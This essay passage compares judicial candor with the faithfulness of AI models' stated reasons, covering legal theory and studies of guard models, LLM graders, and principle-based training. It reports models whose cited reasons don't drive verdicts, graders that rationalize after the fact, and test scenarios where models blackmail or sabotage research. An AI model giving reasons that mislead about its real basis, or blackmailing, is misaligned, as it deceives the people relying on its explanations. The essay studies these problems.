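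They found the same problem with real law. Dutch tort law makes people pay for damage only if, among other things, the wrongful act can be imputed to them. Networks trained on 500 examples decided around 96 percent of all possible cases correctly. But when imputability was the only condition not met, one type of network wrongly found the defendant liable 87.5 percent of the time. Only 16 possible cases depended on that condition alone, so these errors barely lowered the overall score.

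These networks gave no reasons, so they couldn't rationalize. But if a clerk had attached a correct statement of tort law to each verdict, nearly all the resulting opinions would have been sound. Most of the defendants in those 16 cases, and some people in other cases, would have had grounds for complaint.

A similar test exists for guard models, which check conversations against a list of written rules. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, took conversations that broke a rule and deleted only that rule, so the right verdict changed from "unsafe" to "safe". Qwen3-4B changed its verdict to "safe" in 64 percent of cases, and in 82 percent when it reasoned first. But DynaGuard-8B, which its developers had trained to apply written policies, did so in only 36 percent. It had apparently learned what a bad conversation looks like and kept labelling such conversations "unsafe" when no rule forbade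 them.

This is better evidence than most of the legal swaps, because the right answer changes every time, as long as no remaining rule covers the same conduct. It also suggests that written reasoning can help make a verdict depend on its rule. But stronger models still have trouble with supplied rules. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested ten frontier models and found them far from reliable, especially when one rule depended on another.

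A reason can also drive a verdict without being a good legal reason. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) looked for the passages that led a small classifier to predict a human rights violation. Their measurements indicated that the passages they found drove its predictions, but legal experts would rely on substantially different ones. The expert comparison covered only ten cases, but it shows why a lawyer still needs to assess the passages even when tests indicate that they drove the prediction.

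### Explanations that follow a label

Many companies and researchers now use language models to judge other models' writing and give reasons for the verdicts. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, had five small open models choose the better of two summaries and explain the choice. In most of the experiments, one model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so they differed little in quality. The researchers labeled one summary as a language model's work and the other as older software's. They showed the graders false labels first, and when they revealed the true ones, the graders changed 76 to 85 percent of their verdicts, although the summaries hadn't changed.

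The explanations also changed when Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary with redundant sentences. Between 30 and 55 percent of them used language that matched the padding, for example by treating length as detail. Telling the graders to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding raised the share to between 48 and 70 percent. The criteria apparently gave the graders more ways to defend the longer text.

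Making the grader record its evidence before scoring helped. It first wrote notes that quoted the texts but gave no verdict, then scored the summaries from those notes alone. Matching explanations fell to 15 to 26 percent, and revealing the true labels changed only 5 to 22 percent of verdicts. Some of that stability came from ties, which this method produced in 82 to 94 percent of unlabeled comparisons, while the simplest prompt produced almost none. The results also weren't uniform, since with the simplest prompt, false labels moved hardly any verdicts toward the summary they favored.

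Other studies of grading find that verdicts don't always follow the meaning of the criteria. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reports that renumbering the levels of a grading scale could change the grades, even though each level kept its meaning. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a small model often gave the same verdict on an answer written to satisfy a criterion and one written to violate it.

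### Training a model to reason from principles

AI companies also write principles for their own models and train the models to reason from them. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes an early version, which the company used for its o-series reasoning models:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Put the relevant safety rules in the prompt and have a model answer requests, referring to the rules in its chain of thought. Keep the good examples.
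3. Delete the rules from the prompts and train the model on what remains, so that it learns both the rules and how to reason about them.
4. Continue with reinforcement learning, in which a second model that can see the rules scores the answers.

Earlier methods used such rules only to decide which answers to reward, so the model being trained never saw their text. In OpenAI's example, a user sends an encoded request for payment methods that would hide a pornography site from the police. The model decodes it, writes "Let's check the policy", reasons about illicit behavior and refuses.

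It is hard to tell whether the policy produced that refusal. The rules are no longer in the prompt, so a researcher can't simply swap them. The training examples also refer to the rules by design, and an open version of the method, in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), instructs the model to cite policy excerpts. A model trained this way would probably cite its policies even when they made no difference.

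Some successors train on reasons written after the verdict was known. *ConsisGuard* (2026) gives a teacher model the rules, the request and the correct verdict, and has it write a rationale. The developers discard rationales that don't support the verdict. Frank's detective-story writer also starts from the ending. The model trained on these examples still writes its reasons before its verdict, so it doesn't necessarily work backward itself, but all its examples of good reasoning come from a teacher that already had the verdict.

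Measuring whether a model's reasoning agrees with the rules doesn't show whether the rules determined its verdict. *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) had a model score the "faithfulness" of reasoning and answers to a policy from 1 to 5, but a well-written rationalization would also get a 5.

There is better evidence that training on reasons changes behavior. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's models in fictional situations where they could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations reduced misconduct only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples included more reasoning about ethics and values, misconduct fell to about 3 percent.

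Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on stories about well-behaved AI systems and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how it wants Claude to behave and why. This training cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. They worried that a model might learn to recite the constitution without acting on it, but the models that remembered it better also tended to behave better. This is reassuring about the training as a whole, but it doesn't show that a principle quoted in one answer produced that answer.

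Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, separated citing a principle from following it. They invented a world in which a dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. A written Charter bases the choice on skill, recent work and similar criteria, and never mentions cost. A dispatcher who cares about profit picks the cheapest crew. The researchers trained a large open model on 190 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of documents about the Charter, then on 8,192 assignments in which the Charter's choice was also the cheapest crew.

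When the two later conflicted, the model followed the Charter 90 percent of the time. Baines and colleagues then repeated the training with 164 of the assignments (2 percent) changed to favor profit over the Charter, and the new model followed the Charter only 13 percent of the time. In ordinary conversation, though, the two models knew and endorsed the Charter about equally.

In a related experiment, a smaller model learned the task by reinforcement learning and wrote out its reasoning. It often used the Charter to narrow the choice, sometimes quoting it word for word, but then picked the cheapest crew. Baines and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

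The drop from 90 to 13 percent is understandable, because the 164 changed examples were the only ones that showed which motive should win. A new clerk who saw the office choose the cheap crew in every disputed case might draw the same conclusion. Examples favoring the Charter also weakened a model trained on profit, though less, from 92 to 46 percent. The setting is artificial, and most results come from a single training run, but the experiment still shows that a model's ability to quote and endorse its principles is poor evidence that it will rule by them.

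Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Baines and colleagues cite OpenAI research in which such benefits tended to disappear during training for reasoning. Outsiders can't fully see how the companies' methods differ, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

Principles in the prompt can also affect a model's answer. In *Reflect* (2026), a model drafts an answer with a constitution in its prompt, then reasons further about the constitution's principles. On one set of requests, violations fell from 47.3 to 13.3 percent for a Claude model and from 7.7 to 3.5 percent for a GPT model, though further reasoning might have helped even without the principles. *MedConstBench* (2026) gave ten models four constitutions for medical dilemmas. Scores for patient autonomy and justice changed most, while scores for beneficence,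 the duty to help the patient, hardly changed because they were already high. A model that cites beneficence might therefore give the same answer without being told to value it. The citation could still be honest, since the model may have learned that value earlier.

A cleaner test would use questions like those in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026). Each question offers four actions that look defensible, but only one follows a particular article of a constitution that the model isn't shown. A researcher could train two copies of a model on constitutions that differ only in that article, then compare the actions they choose and the articles they cite. If each copy cited its own version of the article but both chose the same action, the article didn't determine their choice.

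Even a principle that does affect the ruling may not explain it fully. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) wrote more than 300,000 requests that set developers' principles against each other, and found thousands of contradictions and ambiguities. According to *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026), two models can read the same principle and disagree about which answer it favors. Llewellyn had a similar complaint about the maxims for reading statutes, which come in opposing pairs. If honesty and kindness favor different answers and a model cites honesty, honesty may have affected its choice, but the citation doesn't explain why the model put honesty ahead of kindness.

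## Must the stated reasons be the real ones?

Suppose a statute requires landlords to give tenants thirty days' written notice before an eviction, and a landlord sues to evict a tenant without giving any. Two judges, Ames and Bell, hear identical copies of the case. Both rule for the tenant, in identical opinions that cite the statute and explain why it applies. Ames ruled that way because the landlord gave no notice. Bell decided against the landlord for shouting at a court clerk, and looked for a legal ground afterwards.

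The two verdicts are equally justified. Wasserstrom's two-level test would pass them both, since it examines the rule and ignores the judge. But the two judges will not decide the next cases alike:

| Landlord | Notice | Verdict the opinion supports | Ames | Bell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rude | Not given | Tenant | Tenant | Tenant |
| Rude | Given | Landlord | Landlord | Tenant |
| Pleasant | Not given | Tenant | Tenant | Landlord |
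| Pleasant | Given | Landlord | Landlord | Landlord |

A lawyer who reads the opinion and tells her clients to send their notices will always be right about how Ames will rule, but if the four kinds of case are equally common, she will be right about Bell only half the time. "He rules against rude landlords" would predict every one of Bell's verdicts but justify none of them. Real dislikes are seldom as strong as the one in the table, but the reason that justifies a verdict can still differ from the one that predicts the next.

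### The case that a sound opinion is enough

Some legal philosophers think Bell has done nothing that affects the verdict. *Judicial Sincerity* (Schwartzman, 2008) quotes Martin Golding, who thought it unfortunate if a judge didn't believe the reasons he gave, but irrelevant to whether the decision was justifiable. Golding wrote, "The justifiability of the decision depends on how well the decision is reasoned."

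The landlord has little basis for complaint, because the court owed him a lawful result and he got one. If he appeals, the higher court will check the opinion against the statute and the record and find no error. American law requires a judge with a personal bias against a party to step aside, which suggests that the judge's mind matters too. But the landlord would need evidence of the bias, and the opinion contains none.

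Bell may not have any evidence either. *A Theory of Judicial Candor* (Fallon, 2017) cites psychological research on motivated reasoning, in which people's wishes and biases affect how they process arguments, often without their noticing. Bell may honestly think the notice persuaded him. He can't knowingly obey a duty to report the true cause of his verdict if he doesn't know what it was.

The realists' answer to this, as Altman (1990) recalls in *Beyond Candor*, was to urge judges to recognize their motivations and disclose them. Altman himself thought this could backfire. In Schwartzman's summary, he argued that a judge who believes that rules settle cases may behave as if they do, and that introspection could destroy this false but useful belief. The judge would still have to be honest about the reasons she was aware of. Heriot (1991), in *Way Beyond Candor*, asked whether this theory contained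 "the seeds of its own rejection". It does seem hard to act on, because a judge whom Altman convinces now knows that her faith in the rules is partly mistaken and can't easily return to it.

A judge can also know that something outside the law influenced his decision. In 2012 Chief Justice John Roberts voted to uphold the part of the Affordable Care Act that required people to have health insurance. According to some accounts, he did so to protect his own legacy and the Court's. Hageman uses this example in *Judicial candor and extralegal reasoning* to argue that extralegal reasons require a legal justification "and no more". On that view, Roberts owed the public a sound legal argument for his vote, whatever his motive.

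### What reasons are for

Whether a sound argument is enough depends on what we want reasons to do. Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, identify four purposes that reasons serve in law:

- They improve the decision, because a person who has to explain herself tends to slow down and take care.
- They support due process, by giving the loser something to contest.
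- They respect the people involved as agents who act on reasons, including the person who decides.
- They strengthen the authority of whoever decides, by making the decision easier to accept and by guiding others.

Bell's opinion serves the last purpose as well as Ames's does. The landlord will probably find it just as persuasive, and other landlords will take the same guidance from it, although the guidance is bad in Bell's court. The opinion does less for due process, because the landlord can dispute the point about notice but can't answer an objection to his manners that nobody has made. Writing the opinion did nothing to improve the decision, since Bell had already made it for another reason.

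Losing parties seem to want reasons. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then an appeals judge, reported that her court offered litigants an immediate decision if they would give up the written opinion. In nearly five years, nobody took the offer. We can't infer from this how much litigants care whether the explanation is the true one, because they had no way to check.

The law professor Frederick Schauer pointed out in *Giving Reasons* (1995) that a judge who gives a reason typically provides "a rule, principle, standard, norm, or maxim broader than the decision itself". A judge who says the tenant wins because the landlord gave no notice has also taken a position on other cases where the landlord gave none, including cases she hasn't seen.

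This commitment binds Bell as well. When a pleasant landlord arrives without a notice, the tenant's lawyer can read Bell's earlier opinion back to him, and Bell may rule for the tenant to avoid embarrassment. Publishing a reason can therefore restrain a judge who never cared about it. But Bell could still rule for the landlord by finding that a friendly conversation in the hallway was as good as a notice, or by believing the landlord's story about a letter that the tenant says never came. The judge who decided to defeat Frank's opponent "on the facts" used the second method.

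Something similar can happen with whole doctrines. Krotoszynski (2022) writes about "constitutional makeweights", doctrines that the Supreme Court adopts but doesn't reliably follow, including the doctrine that courts should stand by their precedents. Fallon discusses a well-known accusation of this kind. In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), three justices relied heavily on precedent to preserve the central holding of *Roe v. Wade* on abortion, apparently despite doubts about whether *Roe* was right. They wrote that overruling a case requires a special reason beyond the belief that it was wrong. Justice Scalia doubted that they meant it, and when the Court overruled a decision in 2003 that had let states criminalize gay sex, he accused the Court of applying the principle only when convenient.

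Scalia's evidence is suggestive at best. The *Casey* justices had allowed for special reasons, and their defenders could say there were some in the 2003 case. Bell's cases in the table differ only in the landlord's manners and the notice. Real cases differ in dozens of ways, and a competent judge can nearly always name a difference that might matter, so it can take many decisions to show that a judge doesn't follow the reasons he gives.

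### Sincere about what?

The best-known defense of honesty in opinions is David Shapiro's *In Defense of Judicial Candor* (1987). Shapiro, a law professor, argued that the ordinary presumption against lying applies with special force to people who hold power over others. Statutes and precedents are supposed to restrain judges, but they can't do much if a judge feels free to believe one thing about them and say another.

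A judge breaches Shapiro's standard by writing or supporting a statement she doesn't believe, or by leaving something out when she intends the omission to mislead or doesn't care whether it does. Shapiro didn't ask judges to disclose everything, because he thought a demand for ever deeper explanations would never end.

Micah Schwartzman thought that Shapiro's defense and most others relied too much on good consequences, such as public trust, which are hard to prove. He tried to derive the duty from what makes a court's power legitimate:

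1. Courts use the force of the state on people who often had no choice about being there. They act legitimately only if they have sufficient reasons for their decisions.
2. People can't examine or challenge reasons they never see, so a judge must publish hers.
3. No judge is infallible, and the most she can do is offer reasons she believes to be sufficient. She is more likely to give good reasons this way than by offering reasons she thinks are bad.
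4. She must therefore publish at least one reason that she believes is sufficient, and must not assert any that she believes are not.

The third step is about probabilities, so it has little force once we have read an opinion and found it sound. Schwartzman's other argument for sincerity is stronger. If judges state their real reasons, critics can challenge those reasons, and the law improves. Otherwise, critics spend years refuting arguments that the judges didn't rely on.

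But Bell may fully satisfy Schwartzman's principle. It requires him to believe that the missing notice is sufficient to justify the verdict, and he can believe that while disliking the landlord. It doesn't require that the notice moved him to decide as he did. The argument about actual grounds seems to require more, because critics who attack Bell's reading of the statute still miss the true ground of his decision.

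Much of the debate becomes easier to follow once we distinguish the different things that a duty of honesty could require. Bell does better or worse depending on the standard and on how well he knows himself:

| What the standard requires | Bell knows the dislike decided it | Bell doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| The reasons are sound (Golding's test of justification) | Meets it | Meets it |
| He believes the reasons are sufficient (Schwartzman) | Meets it | Meets it |
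| He doesn't knowingly mislead (Shapiro) | Probably fails | Meets it |
| He discloses everything he thinks bore on the decision | Fails | Meets it |
| The stated reasons are what produced the verdict | Fails | Fails |

Only the last standard rules out the Bell who doesn't know his own real reasons. If the research on motivated reasoning is right, he is the kind of judge we should expect to meet most often. The last standard is also the only one that would make opinions reliable guides to later cases. But no judge can promise to meet it. He can only promise to try, perhaps by asking himself whether he would have ruled the same way for a landlord he liked.

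In 1985, the appeals judge Richard Posner proposed a partial test of whether a decision is principled. The judge must be able to state its ground truthfully in public without nearly universal condemnation from the profession. Bell could not write that he ruled for the tenant because the landlord was a boor. If he knows that this is his reason, then under the test he should look for another reason that would have led him to the same verdict, or hand the case to a colleague.

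Fallon handles the different standards by separating obligations from ideals. A judge is obliged to make only arguments she believes are valid when she writes for herself, to avoid deliberately misleading readers, and to try conscientiously to make her reasoning intelligible. A judge who breaches any of these obligations deserves serious blame. The ideal also includes disclosing the moral and policy judgments that motivated her. Good judges often fall short of this ideal, and Fallon doesn't consider that a breach of duty.

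His third obligation covers a failure other than lying. In *Pennsylvania v. Union Gas* (1989), Justice Byron White cast the deciding vote on whether Congress could allow certain lawsuits against states in federal court. On that question he explained only that he agreed with Justice Brennan's conclusion, "although I do not agree with much of his reasoning". White was candid about disagreeing, but a lower court with a slightly different lawsuit could learn nothing from his explanation about how to decide it.

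Fallon admits a difficulty with the second obligation, which is that what misleads readers depends on what they expect. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), Brennan wrote that earlier cases had established a test for laws that treat men and women differently, although no earlier case had stated it. Fallon excuses him because informed readers know that judges describe precedents this freely. By the same reasoning, if every lawyer came to assume that opinions conceal what moved the judge, Bell's silence would mislead no one, and judges could weaken the duty by breaching it often enough.

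### Defenders of limited candor

*Craig* also shows why many people would accept less than full disclosure. Brennan wanted a stricter test but couldn't find five votes for it, so he wrote an opinion that a majority would sign. Fallon sees no breach in this, because Brennan did believe that his arguments supported a test at least as strict as the one he announced. A similar defense applies to Wald's colleagues, who chose rationales that could win a majority, provided that they believed the ones they chose. An opinion that recorded every compromise might have made agreement impossible and would have left lower courts with several tests to choose from.

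Scott Idleman went further in *A Prudential Theory of Judicial Candor* (1995). He treated candor as one value that courts must balance against others, including the clarity of the law, good relations among judges, and public confidence, which he thought depended partly on unanimous or nearly unanimous opinions. He also pointed out that a judge who disclosed everything relevant would have to include what she thought of her colleagues. Schwartzman replies that this attacks a position nobody holds, since a duty to give sincere reasons doesn't require a judge to publish her opinions of her colleagues.

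The argument about unanimity is more serious. The usual example is *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision against segregated schools. According to the historical evidence Fallon cites, Justice Stanley Reed still believed the decision was wrong but joined the opinion so that it would be unanimous. That breaches Fallon's obligation unless some exception applies, yet it is hard to wish that Reed had dissented. Schwartzman doubts that unanimity achieved what people claim for it, given the organized resistance that followed across the South. He also notes that the bitterly divided decision in *Bush v. Gore* did not produce the lasting loss of public support that some had predicted. Neither example settles the matter, since we can't know what would have happened if Reed had dissented.

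Mathilde Cohen's *Sincerity and Reason-Giving* (2010) asks in its subtitle when legal decision makers may lie. In a later article, she emphasized that American federal courts have no general duty to give reasons. The Supreme Court, for example, almost never explains why it declines a case. This limits the reach of a duty of candor, because most writers apply it only where a court gives reasons or has to. A judge who would rather not disclose her reasons also has the honest option of giving none, but then nobody can check her reasoning or use it to plan.

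Even the strongest defenders of sincerity allow some lies. Schwartzman considers a judge whose legal system is deeply unjust, and he cites a history of American judges who opposed slavery but had to apply the laws that protected it. Such a judge could apply the law, openly reject it, resign, or pretend that it required something better. Schwartzman and Shapiro both accept that pretending could be right in extraordinary cases, which they think should be rare in a reasonably just society. Such lies also need to be rare to work, because a judge can free someone by misstating the law only if the people who enforce her order still assume that judges mean what they write.

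### When a model gives the reasons

Posner and Saran raise the issue for language models at the end of *Judge AI*. They write that a machine meant to operate like a human judge would have to decide as a realist and explain itself as a formalist, so it would not explain how it actually decides. They find it hard to imagine such judges being acceptable in a democracy.

If their reading of the war-crimes experiment is right, though, democracies already accept human judges who do this. Perhaps people accept them only because they don't know it happens, in which case the objection applies to human judges and models alike. But there are reasons to treat the two differently. Posner and Saran note that human judges vary in their philosophies and strategies. Bell's dislike of rude landlords affects the people in Bell's courtroom, and another judge may have the opposite bias. If thousands of courts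 used the same model, a hidden bias could affect all of them in the same direction. Posner and Saran suggest letting AI resolve some low-stakes disputes under review by human judges. The reviewers would catch bad arguments, but if they read one sound rationale at a time, they would approve every opinion in which Bell followed the statute for the wrong reason.

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues are more pessimistic about machine explanations in general. They argue that reason-giving works mainly through its effect on a human decision maker, who worries about her reputation, her colleagues and the next appeal. A machine that predicts outcomes has no such worries, so explaining its output to the people affected won't make the output more careful or more just. They also doubt that these explanations can respect human agency or give people what the law usually means by an explanation. The explanations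 do serve the fourth purpose very well, because they make decisions easier to accept, but the paper treats this as a danger, since a fluent explanation can persuade people to accept a decision they should contest. It concludes that a legal right to an explanation could sometimes do more harm than good.

Their argument is strongest for explanations that a system produces after its decision. It needs some adjustment for models that reason in writing first, because asking for reasons before the choice changed what models chose in the experiments on moral dilemmas. Reasons written first can therefore still serve part of the first purpose. The danger they see in the fourth purpose remains, and it would grow as models got better at writing.

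AI companies have set their own standards. OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, said in versions from 2025 that models should not mislead users by making false statements or by deliberately withholding something that would materially change their understanding. This is close to Shapiro's standard for judges. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 sets a stricter standard. It allows the reasoning before an answer to be exploratory, but says that this reasoning should lead continuously into the answer and reflect the true reasoning behind Claude's behavior.

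That is the last standard in the table, which no judge can promise to meet. A model can fail it without any intention to deceive. Claude 3.5 Haiku would have failed it when it worked backward from a user's answer, regardless of what it could detect about its own processing. Both documents state what the companies want, but they aren't evidence that the models comply.

People need different kinds of reasons from a model for different purposes. Suppose a benefits agency uses a model to decide 10,000 claims and sends each rejected applicant a letter that cites a rule. An applicant who wants to know whether her rejection was lawful needs a justifying reason, and a lawyer can check the letter against the rule and her file. The agency needs to know whether the model will decide the next 10,000 claims by the rules it cites. It can't learn this from the letters, even if they are all sound, because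 models that cite the right legal authority often fail to change their verdicts correctly when that authority changes.

The agency can, however, test whether the stated reasons are the real ones without asking the model to examine its own motives. It can resubmit a sample of claims several times each, changing the condition cited in the letter in some copies and only the applicant's name or tone in others. If the decisions change with the condition but not with the name or tone, the letters are a fair guide to what the model will do. A court can't run this test on Bell, because Bell would remember the landlord.
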